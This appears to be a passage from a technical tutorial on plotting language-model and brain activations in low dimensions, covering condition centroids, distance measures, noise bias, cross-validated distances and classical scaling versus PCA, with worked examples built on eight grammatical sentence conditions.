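# Low-dimensional plots of model activations: multidimensional scaling, related projections, and what they can show about representational structure

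## Activations, conditions and the idea of representational geometry

A low-dimensional activation plot is a scatter plot of a neural network's internal states. To make one, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the numbers it computes at a chosen stage, average them for each kind of input, and plot each average as a point in two or three dimensions. Readers take nearby points to mean that those kinds of input put the network into similar states. Neuroscientists make the same kind of plot from recordings of brain cells. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, researchers use these plots to argue that a language model arranges a set of concepts in a line, a ring or a pair of clusters.

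Each of those averages is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but a flat plot can show only two per point. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places points in a few dimensions so that their distances match a given table of distances as closely as possible. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the points spread out most. Both methods leave each point with far fewer coordinates, and readers need to know what data went into the plot to judge it.

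### From a sentence to a point

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. The list at a given token position after a given layer is called an activation vector. If it contains 4,096 numbers, it can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, called the full space, with each number as a coordinate. A six-token sentence in a forty-layer model yields 240 such vectors. A plot normally uses one of them per sentence, so "the model's representation of the sentence" always means its representation at some layer and some position.

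Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model handles three yes/no properties of short English sentences: whether the verb is in the past tense, whether the subject is plural, and whether the sentence contains a negation. The combinations give eight conditions, from "The dog barks." to "The dogs did not bark." She writes 200 sentences for each condition, with different animals and different verbs, runs all 1,600 through the model, and keeps the activation vector at the full stop after layer 20. For each condition $c$ she then takes the average of its $n_c = 200$ vectors,

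$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} h_i ,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation vector of sentence $i$. This average is the condition centroid. It keeps whatever the 200 sentences have in common and blurs the rest, including which animal did the barking.

Her choice of conditions limits what she can find. If the model sorts sentences by animal far more strongly than by tense, eight grammatical centroids will never reveal it. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, avoided this problem by treating each of 92 photographs as its own condition. Earlier brain-imaging work had averaged over categories such as faces. They point out that such averages presuppose a category structure and so cannot test whether the brain has one.

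### From points to distances

The researcher measures the distance between every pair of the eight centroids, $D_{ij} = \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert$, and records the results in an eight-by-eight table called the dissimilarity matrix. The matrix is symmetric and its diagonal is zero, so it is fully determined by 28 distances, one for each pair of centroids.

Real activations are messy, but an idealised case shows how the table works. Let each property move the centroid by a fixed amount in a direction of its own, at right angles to the other two: negation by 3 units, tense by 2, number by 1. The eight centroids then sit at the corners of a box, and Pythagoras supplies the distances. From "The dog barks." they are:

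| Condition | Properties that differ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The dogs bark. | number | 1.00 |
| The dog barked. | tense | 2.00 |
| The dogs barked. | tense, number | 2.24 |
| The dog does not bark. | negation | 3.00 |
| The dogs do not bark. | negation, number | 3.16 |
| The dog did not bark. | negation, tense | 3.61 |
| The dogs did not bark. | all three | 3.74 |

The other seven rows of the matrix hold the same numbers in a different order.

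Representational geometry is the arrangement of the conditions in the full space, described by the distances and angles between them. Shifting or rotating the whole set of points does not change this geometry, so researchers can compare two networks of different sizes, or a network and a brain, without matching individual units between them.

Two representations can also hold information about the same conditions but differ in geometry. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, give an example from human colour vision. A decoder, which is a classifier trained to read a label from recorded activity, identified the colour on the screen most accurately from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But the distances between colours matched the way people perceive them only in V4, a later area that also held colour information.

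### What people claim to see

Readers of a plot usually look for a shape rather than looking up individual distances. Most of what they report can be reduced to six claims, each about the full space.

| Claim | What it asserts about the centroids in the full space |
|---|---|
| Clusters | Any two centroids in the same group lie closer together than any two from different groups. |
| Separation of two groups | Some flat boundary has all of one group on one side and all of the other group on the other. |
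| Ordered line | The centroids follow a line or gentle curve in the order of some variable, so that distance grows with the gap in rank. |
| Ring | The centroids lie near a circle in cyclic order, and the last is as close to the first as to its other neighbour. |
| Grid | Each of two or more variables has its own direction, and a centroid's position is the sum of one step per variable. |
| Parallel displacements | Changing one variable moves the centroid by the same vector, whatever values the other variables have. |

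A line or a ring needs a variable with more than two values. On a perfect ring of radius $r$, months that are $k$ steps apart lie $2r\sin(\pi k/12)$ apart, so December is as far from January as June is from July. The box of eight sentences can illustrate the other four claims. It is the smallest possible three-way grid, and all three of its properties produce parallel displacements. Only negation produces clusters, because two sentences that agree on negation are at most 2.24 apart and two that disagree are at least 3 apart. Tense does not produce clusters, because two past-tense sentences can be 3.16 apart while a past and a present one can be 2 apart. A flat boundary still separates past from present. Kriegeskorte and Kievit draw this situation as one of ten hypothetical geometries, showing a single cluster of items that a straight cut divides into two categories.

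Separation is a much weaker claim than it looks. There are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four. In the perfect box, a flat boundary can make seven of those splits. It cannot, for example, separate the sentences that are either past or negated, but not both, from the rest. But sampling noise in 4,096 dimensions will push the eight centroids slightly out of the box in unrelated directions, and a flat boundary can then make all 35 splits, including the meaningless ones. How much a separation means depends on how wide the gap is compared with the scatter of the individual activation vectors around their centroids.

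Parallel displacement is a stricter condition than accurate decoding, as an experiment on mice shows. Lin and Zhou (2024), in *Hippocampal and orbitofrontal neurons contribute to complementary aspects of associative structure*, trained mice on pairs of odour sequences in which one sequence ended in a reward and the other did not. After about three days, decoders using all the imaged cells told the two sequences of a pair apart with perfect accuracy in both the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex. Lin and Zhou then compared the direction that separated the sequences in one pair with the direction that separated those in another pair. The two directions were similar in the orbitofrontal cortex and much less so in the hippocampus, a difference between the regions that the decoding accuracies did not show.

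### From psychology to language models

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) began as a way to map things that nobody could measure directly. The procedure in Torgerson's *Multidimensional Scaling* (1952) converts people's comparisons of stimuli into relative distances, estimates the constant needed to make them absolute, and then finds how many dimensions the distances require and where each stimulus lies. According to Meulman's *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, Roger Shepard, working at Bell Telephone Laboratories, dropped the assumption that a known formula relates judged similarity to distance. His method, published in 1962, required only that the rank order match, so that more similar pairs lie closer together. In 1964, Joseph Kruskal reformulated the task as a fitting problem with an explicit measure of mismatch, which he called stress.

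These psychologists had only the judgments, and the map was their best estimate of a mental space that no instrument could measure. A researcher with activation vectors has the original coordinates and can check every feature of her map against them.

Neuroscientists began using MDS in the late 1990s, when Shimon Edelman and colleagues applied it to patterns of activity from brain scans. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) made the dissimilarity matrix itself the object of study, so that researchers could compare brain recordings, behaviour and computational models by comparing their matrices. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used this approach to compare the responses of 674 monkey neurons with human brain scans. In the MDS maps of both species, animate objects fell on one side and inanimate objects on the other, with faces and body parts in separate regions of the animate side. Kriegeskorte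 and colleagues treat these maps as exploratory. They used the matrices to test the match between the species, and they write that hypotheses suggested by the maps need separate experiments.

The language-model plots of 2025 and 2026 continue this practice, with the coordinates of a layer in place of neurons and with months, emotions or combinations of task variables as conditions. Some other maps of models are made from outputs instead of activations. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models that accept both images and text to rate the similarity of 360 photographs of rocks, pair by pair, on a scale from 1 to 9, and ran MDS on the 64,620 ratings. They describe this as probing internal geometry, but maps of such ratings are closer to Torgerson's than to a plot of activations. They measured distances between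 internal vectors only for two other kinds of network: image classifiers and encoders trained to match pictures with captions.

Their results also show that the match between model and human maps can depend heavily on the number of dimensions. An eight-dimensional map from OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the human dimension for red-green hue poorly, with a correlation of 0.32. A ten-dimensional map, rotated to fit the human one, reached 0.80. Extra dimensions allow more ways to rotate the map into a good fit, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

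### Eight conditions in two monkeys

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) includes a plot with the same design as the eight sentences. Two monkeys had learned to look at one of two targets, left or right. On each trial, a picture signaled whether to stay with the target of the previous trial or shift to the other one. A vertical rectangle or a yellow square meant stay, and a horizontal rectangle or a purple square meant shift. Rule, shape and previous response each have two values, which gives eight conditions. A fourth variable, the current response, follows from the rule and the previous response.

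For each condition the researchers averaged the firing rates of 205 neurons in one monkey and 188 in the other, over 300 milliseconds while the picture was on the screen. They divided the distance between two averages by the spread of the single trials along the line that joins them, so that a gap counts for less where the activity is noisy:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}} .$$

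MDS then placed the eight points in three dimensions. The published figure repeats the map four times for each monkey, and lines in each copy connect the conditions that share a value of one variable. The figure accompanies the finding that the first monkey's neurons grouped the conditions by the shape of the picture and the second monkey's by the rule.

The lines warrant some caution because they are drawn from the labels and suggest a grouping that a reader might not see in eight bare points. The researchers also chose the 300-millisecond window because the two monkeys differed strongly in it. They write that MDS preserves the distances between conditions, but eight points can require seven dimensions, so a three-dimensional map may only approximate those distances.

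None of this undermines the finding, because it does not rest on the map. Fascianelli and colleagues trained decoders on the recorded activity, tested them on conditions left out of the training, and compared the scores with those from scrambled data. They then re-examined the behaviour and found a difference that nobody had noticed before. Both monkeys were equally accurate, but the first monkey's reaction times varied with the shape and the second monkey's with the rule. The researchers acknowledge that two animals are a small sample. They also studied 80 small recurrent networks (networks that carry their state from one time step to the next) trained on the same task, and described the geometry of each by its decoder scores. Networks that needed more training to reach the required accuracy tended to encode the rule more strongly relative to the shape, with an absolute correlation of about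 0.5.

In the second monkey, no flat boundary could separate rectangles from squares across all eight conditions, but a decoder could distinguish a rectangle from a square under the same rule. The neurons therefore carried information about shape, even though a plot grouped by shape would show rectangles and squares mixed together.

A map can also suggest structure that isn't there. If the three properties of the eight sentences have equal weight, the box becomes a cube. Seen along its long diagonal, a cube has six corners on a regular hexagon and the other two on top of each other in the middle. A reader would report a ring of six conditions, although no variable in the design is cyclic. Principal component analysis doesn't rule out this view, because the cube's corners have equal variance in every direction. With the original weights of 3, 2 and 1, the best two-dimensional projection keeps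 13/14 of the variance, about 93 percent, but places each singular condition exactly on top of its plural.

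## Choosing activations and averaging them by condition

The researcher comparing eight kinds of sentence made most of her decisions before plotting anything. She used activations from layer 20 at the full stop, 200 sentences per condition, and straight-line distance. With the same model, other choices would have produced different distances and sometimes a different shape in the plot.

### Layer, position and prompts

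The first layers of a language model mostly process the input words and the last few prepare the next token, so researchers who study meaning usually pick a layer in between. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) uses a layer about two-thirds of the way through Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later experiments in the paper suggested that layers around that depth represent the emotion that influences the upcoming words.

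Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, measured how much the choice of layer matters. Lee gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 85 statements built from 17 philosophical puzzles, such as a square circle or a sentence that calls itself false. The model had to label each statement coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. At each of 35 depths, Lee trained a linear classifier to tell the coherent statements from the rest, a task on which guessing scores 0.50. The classifier scored 0.50 on the vectors that enter the first layer, 0.69 at layer 12, 0.79 at layer 18 and 0.76 at the end. The best of 35 scores is likely to be high partly by chance, so Lee multiplied its P value by 35, from 0.0005 to 0.0175. That correction can't be applied to a plot, so authors who show a single layer should explain why they chose it, and preferably show its neighbours too.

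Token position matters because the vector at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones. In "The dog did not bark.", the vector at "dog" cannot reflect the negation. The vector at the last token can reflect the whole prompt, so it is the natural choice for short prompts. A story's theme runs through many tokens, so researchers usually average the vectors across them.

Token position can also affect the map. If every word is one token, the full stop is the fourth token of "The dog barks." and the sixth of "The dog did not bark." GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding of the token there. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, averaged over many texts and found a wavy pattern from those vectors in every layer. In such a model, part of the distance between affirmative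 and negative sentences would come from their difference in length. Lee tested for this with a classifier that used only the token count, and it scored just 0.54.

Published studies differ widely in how many prompts they use for each point. *Emotion Concepts* used 1,200 stories for each of its 171 emotions. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) use much the same method with far fewer prompts. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) does not average, and takes each month's activations from a single sentence, such as "The month of the year is January."

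| Study | Model | Conditions | Prompts per condition | Tokens | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 emotions | 1,200 | average from the 50th on | about two-thirds through |
| *Reading Between The Lines* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23 emotions | 125 | average from position 50 on | 21 of 32 |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Apertus-8B, Gemma-4-E4B | emotions | 9 | average over the story | 1–31 and 1–40 |
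| *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* | Gemma 2 2B | months, years, US states | 1 | last | all 26 |

Matching the content across conditions also helps. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same 100 topics for every emotion, with 12 stories on each. A topic's effect is therefore about the same in every emotion's average and mostly cancels in the differences between averages. The month sentences are identical except for the month, but a ring found with one sentence might not appear with another.

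### What an average leaves out

A centroid shows the middle of a cloud of activation vectors but not its spread. Suppose two conditions have unit variance in each of 4,096 dimensions and their centroids lie 10 units apart. A typical vector is then 64 units from its own centroid, more than six times the gap, yet the two clouds hardly overlap. How well a flat boundary separates them depends on the spread along the line joining the centroids. The standard deviation along that line is 1, so a boundary halfway along it is five standard deviations from either centroid. If the standard deviation along the line were 10, the same boundary would misclassify about 31 percent of the vectors, but the plot of the centroids would look the same. Drawing the individual vectors as faint dots behind the centroids helps, though it shows only their spread in the plotted directions.

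Averaging can also erase a distinction completely. This happens in the eight-sentence box if we look at the tense and negation directions, with the origin in the middle, and regroup the sentences by exclusive-or. Group A then contains the sentences that are past or negated but not both, and Group B contains the others.

| Sentence | Group | Tense coordinate | Negation coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
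| The dog barked. | A | +1 | −1.5 |
| The dog does not bark. | A | −1 | +1.5 |
| The dog barks. | B | −1 | −1.5 |
| The dog did not bark. | B | +1 | +1.5 |

Both groups average to (0, 0), so a map of the two centroids would show a single point. But every sentence is at least 2 units from every sentence in the other group, and the sign of the product of the two coordinates classifies them all correctly. The groups differ in how tense and negation vary together, which is lost in averaging. A researcher who thinks to treat the four combinations of tense and negation as separate conditions would recover the difference.

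If a model had a separate direction for the exclusive-or rule, the two groups would have different centroids. Coinciding centroids are therefore evidence against such a direction, but they do not show that the model lacks the information. A centroid can also lie in a region that contains no input's activation. For example, if the activations for the twelve months form a ring, their average lies in the empty centre.

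### Why noisy centroids look too far apart

When the same picture evokes a different response on each trial, neuroscientists call the variation noise. But a language model normally computes the same activations each time it is run on the same prompt with the same settings. When Lee repeated the whole extraction, the new files matched the old ones byte for byte.

For a model, noise is the variation between prompts within a condition. Running the same ten sentences again would give the same average activation, or centroid, but ten sentences about ten other animals would give a slightly different one. This noise matters only if a researcher wants to draw conclusions about sentences she did not use, because the centroid is exact for the ten she did.

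This noise has a systematic effect on distances. Write the measured centroid of condition $i$ as the true centroid plus an error, $\hat\mu_i = \mu_i + e_i$. The squared distance between two measured centroids is then

$$\lVert \hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2 + 2(\mu_i - \mu_j)\cdot(e_i - e_j) + \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert^2 .$$

The errors average zero, so the middle term does too. The last term is a square and can only add. Let $\Sigma_i$ be the covariance matrix of the activation vectors in condition $i$, and let its trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_i)$, be the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Averaging over $n_i$ independent prompts divides that sum by $n_i$. If the errors of the two conditions are also independent of each other, the expected value is

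$$E\,\lVert \hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_i)}{n_i} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_j)}{n_j} .$$

*On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam, 2016) describes the same problem in brain scans, where the measured distance between two conditions is above zero even when their true patterns are identical.

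In thousands of dimensions the bias can swamp the signal. With 4,096 dimensions, unit variance and 10 prompts per condition, each trace is 4,096 and the bias is 409.6 + 409.6 = 819.2. Take one pair of conditions that are truly 10 units apart and another pair that are 20 apart. Their squared distances of 100 and 400 appear on average as 919.2 and 1,219.2, and the 2:1 ratio of distances shrinks to 1.15:1. More prompts reduce the bias in proportion:

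| Prompts per condition | Bias | 100 appears as | 400 appears as | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 819.2 | 919.2 | 1,219.2 | 1.15 |
| 200 | 41.0 | 141.0 | 441.0 | 1.77 |
| 1,200 | 6.8 | 106.8 | 406.8 | 1.95 |

An equal bias for every pair preserves the order of the distances but makes the conditions look almost equidistant. Unequal bias is worse because it adds structure that isn't there. Suppose that all eight conditions are truly 10 units from one another, and that seven have 200 prompts but the eighth has only 10. The estimated distances would be about 11.9 between any two of the seven, and about 23 between the eighth and each of the others. On a map, the eighth would look like an outlier only because its sample is small. A condition with unusually varied prompts would also appear too far from the others.

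Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, warn that correlated errors also distort the distances. If the present-tense and past-tense conditions use the same animals and verbs, as in "The dog barks." and "The dog barked.", their averages share much of the error. The shared error cancels, so the bias is smaller than the formula predicts. This helps when every condition uses the same words, but when only some do, those conditions look closer together than they are.

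### Distances without the bias

The bias arises because the calculation multiplies an error by itself. A cross-validated distance avoids this by estimating the difference between two centroids twice, from separate prompts. The researcher splits the prompts of each condition into halves A and B and multiplies the two estimates:

$$\hat d_{ij}^{\,2} = (\hat\mu_i^{A} - \hat\mu_j^{A})\cdot(\hat\mu_i^{B} - \hat\mu_j^{B}) .$$

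Each bracket contains the true difference plus an error. The errors in half A are independent of those in half B, so their product averages zero, and the estimate on average equals the true squared distance. In the example above, the estimates average 100 and 400 even with 10 prompts per condition. If the data are split into more than two parts, the researcher takes the product for every pair of parts and averages the results.

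Individual estimates still vary. Diedrichsen and colleagues' variance formula gives the estimate of 100 a standard deviation of about 27 if the ten prompts are split into two halves, and about 21 if each prompt is treated as a separate part. Estimates of larger distances vary more, and the errors of two distances that share a condition tend to go in the same direction, so one badly estimated centroid can shift a whole row of the matrix.

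When two conditions are identical, about half of the cross-validated estimates of their squared distance are negative. A plot can't show a negative squared distance, and setting it to zero brings back some of the bias. Negative values are still useful in the distance matrix, because estimates for identical conditions should scatter around zero. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) gives this interpretable zero as an advantage of cross-validated distances over conventional ones. It also found, using simulations and four brain-imaging datasets, that distances measure how much two patterns differ substantially more reliably than classifier accuracy does.

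Cross-validation fails if the halves are not independent. Lee's statements include three rewordings of each puzzle. If the original were in half A and a rewording in half B, much the same error would enter both brackets and the bias would return. Lee kept all versions of a puzzle on the same side of the split when testing the classifiers, and the same rule should be used when computing distances. Cross-validation also corrects only the distance matrix, so a principal component analysis of the centroids still contains the noise.

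### Which distance to use

Most papers use one of four measures, which differ mainly in what they ignore. Here $x$ and $y$ are two centroids.

| Measure | Definition | Unaffected by |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | $\lVert x-y \rVert$ | adding the same vector to every centroid |
| Cosine | $1 - \dfrac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$ | the length of either vector |
| Correlation | cosine distance after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own coordinates | length, and a constant added to all coordinates of a vector |
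| Mahalanobis | $\sqrt{(x-y)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-y)}$ | adding the same vector to every centroid, and stretching or rotating the axes |

Euclidean distance is the simplest measure and the closest to what a map is supposed to show. *Representational models*, a comparison of methods for analysing brain activity, favours Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances because they don't depend on the baseline from which a researcher measures activity.

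The best argument for cosine distance is that, in most current language models, a normalisation step rescales each vector before the next component uses it. Two vectors that differ only in length therefore have nearly the same effect on that component.

Correlation distance comes from work on brains and behaviour. Nastase, Connolly and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Selectively Reshapes the Geometry of Distributed Semantic Representation*, used it on brain scans, where it made their results independent of a region's overall activity. The average over a model's 4,096 coordinates seldom has such a clear meaning. GPT-2 is a partial exception, because its normalisation already subtracts that average.

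Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which prompts of the same condition vary a lot. Fascianelli and colleagues used a distance for their monkey data that does something similar along a single line. Diedrichsen and colleagues describe the Mahalanobis distance as the information that the best linear decoder could extract if the noise were Gaussian. It measures how easily such a decoder could tell two conditions apart, which may be what the researcher wants to know, but a plot of these distances no longer shows how the points are arranged in the model's own coordinates.

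It also requires an estimate of $\Sigma$. In 4,096 dimensions this matrix has almost 8.4 million distinct entries, and eight conditions with ten prompts each supply 80 vectors. An estimate from so few vectors has no inverse. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ with its own diagonal:

$$\tilde\Sigma = h\,\mathrm{diag}(\hat\Sigma) + (1-h)\,\hat\Sigma .$$

According to Diedrichsen and colleagues, values of $h$ around 0.4 usually work well for brain scans. In tests on neural data by Schütt and colleagues, shrinkage helped in some circumstances and never made it harder to tell competing models of the brain apart. A network layer with thousands of coordinates, measured on a few dozen prompts, may well need a different $h$.

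### Centring and scaling

Centring subtracts the mean of all centroids from each one. This leaves the Euclidean distances between centroids unchanged but can greatly change their cosines. For example, the centroids (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but after centring they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. If there are only two conditions and their centroids differ, however slightly, the cosine after centring is always −1.

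Activation vectors at one layer tend to share a large component, which pushes every raw cosine towards 1, and centring removes it. Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the mean over all their emotions, so the resulting cosines depend on which emotions are in the set. Without the unpleasant emotions, the mean would move towards the pleasant ones, and the cosines between the pleasant ones would fall.

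*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* and Sofroniew and colleagues also run emotionally neutral texts through the model, find the principal components that explain half of the variance in the resulting activations, and remove those directions from the emotion vectors. Unlike centring, this changes the Euclidean distances between the vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without this step.

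The order of subtraction and normalisation also matters. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applied the final normalisation of Google's Gemma to emotion vectors after the subtraction. That normalisation multiplies coordinates by learned gains of up to about 82. The baseline in an ordinary activation vector limits the effect of these gains, but subtracting one average from another removes that baseline, so the gains amplified directions unrelated to emotion.

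Scaling to unit length carries a similar risk. Scaling the individual vectors before averaging gives every prompt equal weight. Scaling the centred centroids afterwards moves a condition close to the overall mean as far out as the most distinctive one, and amplifies its noise. For unit vectors, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so the two distances carry the same information, but classical scaling, a form of MDS, needs the square root of the cosine distance.

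### When vector length takes over

Differences in length can easily outweigh differences in direction. Two vectors of length 1,000 that point 5 degrees apart are 87 units from each other, while two vectors of lengths 1,000 and 1,100 that point in the same direction are 100 units apart.

At layer 12, the first principal component of Lee's 85 activation vectors tracked vector length almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99995. It held 92.2 percent of the variance, a figure that a reader would normally take as a sign that the plot is faithful. After Lee scaled every vector to unit length, the first component held only 26.1 percent.

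Of the four layers Lee plotted, layer 12 also had the most variance explained by two components, at 94.3 percent. The figure was 74.4 percent at layer 18, where the classifier did best. The four labels did not form separate clusters at any of these layers. Vector length also affected Lee's analysis with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation vector as a small number of active features. Several features Lee picked out as typical of one label correlated strongly with vector length, at up to 0.91.

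The longest vectors occur at the start of a text. Ning and colleagues ran passages from old books through GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA-7B, and in the middle layers of both models the first token's vectors were far longer than the rest. In LLaMA, it hardly mattered which token came first, since the vast majority of tokens in its vocabulary produced very long vectors when entered on their own. A few such points stretch a plot's axes and squeeze the other points into a blob, so Ning and colleagues often left out the first token or scaled all vectors to unit length.

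Averaging over a whole story doesn't remove the problem. The first token's activation has a weight of 1/100 in the average for a 100-token story and 1/300 for a 300-token one, so it pulls the averages of short stories further in its direction. Starting at the 50th token avoids this, although Sofroniew and colleagues started there because they expected the emotion to be apparent by then.

A similar problem arises in plots that combine several layers. With the first token excluded, the vectors in both GPT-2 and LLaMA grew longer from layer to layer and jumped in length in the last block, so the late layers dominated an unscaled plot. Ning and colleagues scaled the vectors to unit length before comparing layers. They also ran principal component analysis without centring, to keep the origin in place. Without centring, the first component can point from the origin to the average vector, a direction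 that reveals little about how the conditions differ.

GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B date from 2019 and 2023, and newer models may behave differently. Plotting the first component against vector length is an easy way to check. Unit scaling isn't a safe default either, because length may carry information, such as how strongly a text expresses an emotion. Scaling also moves every point onto a sphere, where the parallel edges of the eight-sentence box are generally no longer parallel. A researcher who wants to claim parallel displacements should measure them before scaling.

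## Computing the map with classical scaling, principal components or stress

"Multidimensional scaling" (MDS) refers to several procedures that can produce different maps from the same dissimilarity matrix. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three. Classical scaling finds the coordinates by matrix algebra. Metric MDS moves points until their distances fit the matrix as well as possible, and nonmetric MDS tries to fit only the order of the distances. When the distances are Euclidean, classical scaling gives the same map as principal component analysis (PCA). Many people believe this holds for every kind of MDS, a mistake that *Generalized Biplots for Multidimensional Scaled Projections* (2017) attributes to confusion over the names. Readers therefore need a caption that names the specific procedure, not just "MDS".

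### Classical scaling of a rectangle

Suppose that at some other layer, changing the tense of any of the four singular sentences from the earlier example moves the centroid by 3 units, and negation moves it by 4 units at a right angle to that. The four centroids then form a rectangle with diagonals of 5 units. Classical scaling can recover the rectangle from the six distances between the centroids alone.

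The first step is to square the distances. With the sentences in the order "The dog barks.", "The dog barked.", "The dog does not bark.", "The dog did not bark.", the squared distances are

$$D^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&9&16&25\\9&0&25&16\\16&25&0&9\\25&16&9&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second step is double-centring:

$$B=-\tfrac12 HD^{(2)}H,\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{T},$$

where $n$ is the number of conditions, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. In practice this means subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, adding back the mean of the whole matrix, and multiplying by −½. Here all those means are 12.5, so 9 becomes 1.75, 16 becomes −1.75, and so on:

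$$B=\begin{pmatrix}6.25&1.75&-1.75&-6.25\\1.75&6.25&-6.25&-1.75\\-1.75&-6.25&6.25&1.75\\-6.25&-1.75&1.75&6.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, show why this works. If $x_i$ is the position of condition $i$ measured from the centre of all the points, then

$$D_{ij}^2=\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\lVert x_j\rVert^2-2\,x_i\cdot x_j .$$

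The first term is constant along each row and the second is constant down each column, so centring removes both. Multiplying by −½ then leaves the inner product $x_i\cdot x_j$. Each 6.25 on the diagonal is the squared distance, 2.5², from a corner of the rectangle to its centre.

The third step is to find the eigenvectors of $B$, the vectors that $B$ only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalues, which are the stretching factors. The vector ½(1, 1, −1, −1) has eigenvalue 16, ½(1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 9, and the other two eigenvalues are zero. Mardia and Riley (2021) show in *The Classical Multidimensional Scaling Revisited* that the eigenvalues must add up to the sum of the squared distances over all pairs, divided by $n$. The rectangle's eigenvalues pass this check, since 16 + 9 = 25 and 100/4 = 25.

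Finally, the researcher multiplies each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue and uses the results as coordinates:

| Condition | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| The dog barks. | 2 | 1.5 |
| The dog barked. | 2 | −1.5 |
| The dog does not bark. | −2 | 1.5 |
| The dog did not bark. | −2 | −1.5 |

These points are 3, 4 and 5 units apart, as they should be. Leaving out the square roots, an easy mistake, would turn the rectangle into a square, because every entry of both eigenvectors is ½ or −½.

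With more conditions there are usually more than two positive eigenvalues, and a flat map uses the two largest. For Euclidean distances the result is a projection, so no distance in the map is longer than the original. No flat projection of the centroids loses less total squared distance. The map is not necessarily the best fit to the distances, however, because classical scaling minimises the error in the inner products, which gives the same answer as minimising the error in the distances only when the fit is perfect (*Structure-Property Maps with Kernel Principal Covariates Regression*, 2020).

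### The same map from principal components

PCA starts from the coordinates instead of the distances. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the centroids with their mean subtracted. Classical scaling takes the eigenvectors of the $n$ by $n$ matrix $B=XX^{T}$. PCA takes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\tfrac1n X^{T}X$, which has one row and one column per activation dimension.

*Orthogonal projections of hypercubes* (2025) gives a short proof that they lead to the same map. Suppose $u$ is an eigenvector of $B$ with length 1 and eigenvalue $\lambda>0$, so that $XX^{T}u=\lambda u$. Multiply both sides by $X^{T}$:

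$$X^{T}X\,(X^{T}u)=\lambda\,(X^{T}u).$$

So $X^{T}u$ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, with eigenvalue $\lambda/n$. Scaled to length 1, it is the principal component $v=X^{T}u/\sqrt\lambda$. Projecting the centroids onto it gives $Xv=XX^{T}u/\sqrt\lambda=\sqrt\lambda\,u$, which is the coordinate from classical scaling. For the rectangle, the eigenvalues 16 and 9 become variances of 4 and 2.25.

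With eight conditions and 4,096 dimensions, the researcher can therefore work with an eight-by-eight matrix. The formula for $v$ also gives each map axis as a direction in the full space, so she can project new activation vectors onto the same map. She could not get those directions from the distances alone.

All this assumes that she fits the principal components to the centroids. Some researchers fit them to all the individual activation vectors and then project the centroids, which can produce a very different plot. Suppose that every condition uses the same animals, and that the choice of animal moves the activations along a third direction, at right angles to tense and negation. Suppose also that the variance across all the sentences is 100 for animal, 4 for negation and 2.25 for tense. The first component is then the animal direction, on which the four centroids coincide, and the second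 is negation. In the plot, each present-tense centroid falls on the same point as a past-tense one, so the rectangle becomes two points. The plot retains about 98 percent of the variance of the individual vectors but only 64 percent of the variance among the centroids.

Principal components can reasonably be fitted either to all the vectors or to the condition centroids. Fitting to all the vectors shows how the differences between conditions compare with other variation in the data, but it gives conditions with more prompts more influence. Fitting to the centroids shows the differences between conditions as clearly as possible, including any that come from sampling error. A caption should state which fit was used.

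### When the distances don't fit in any space

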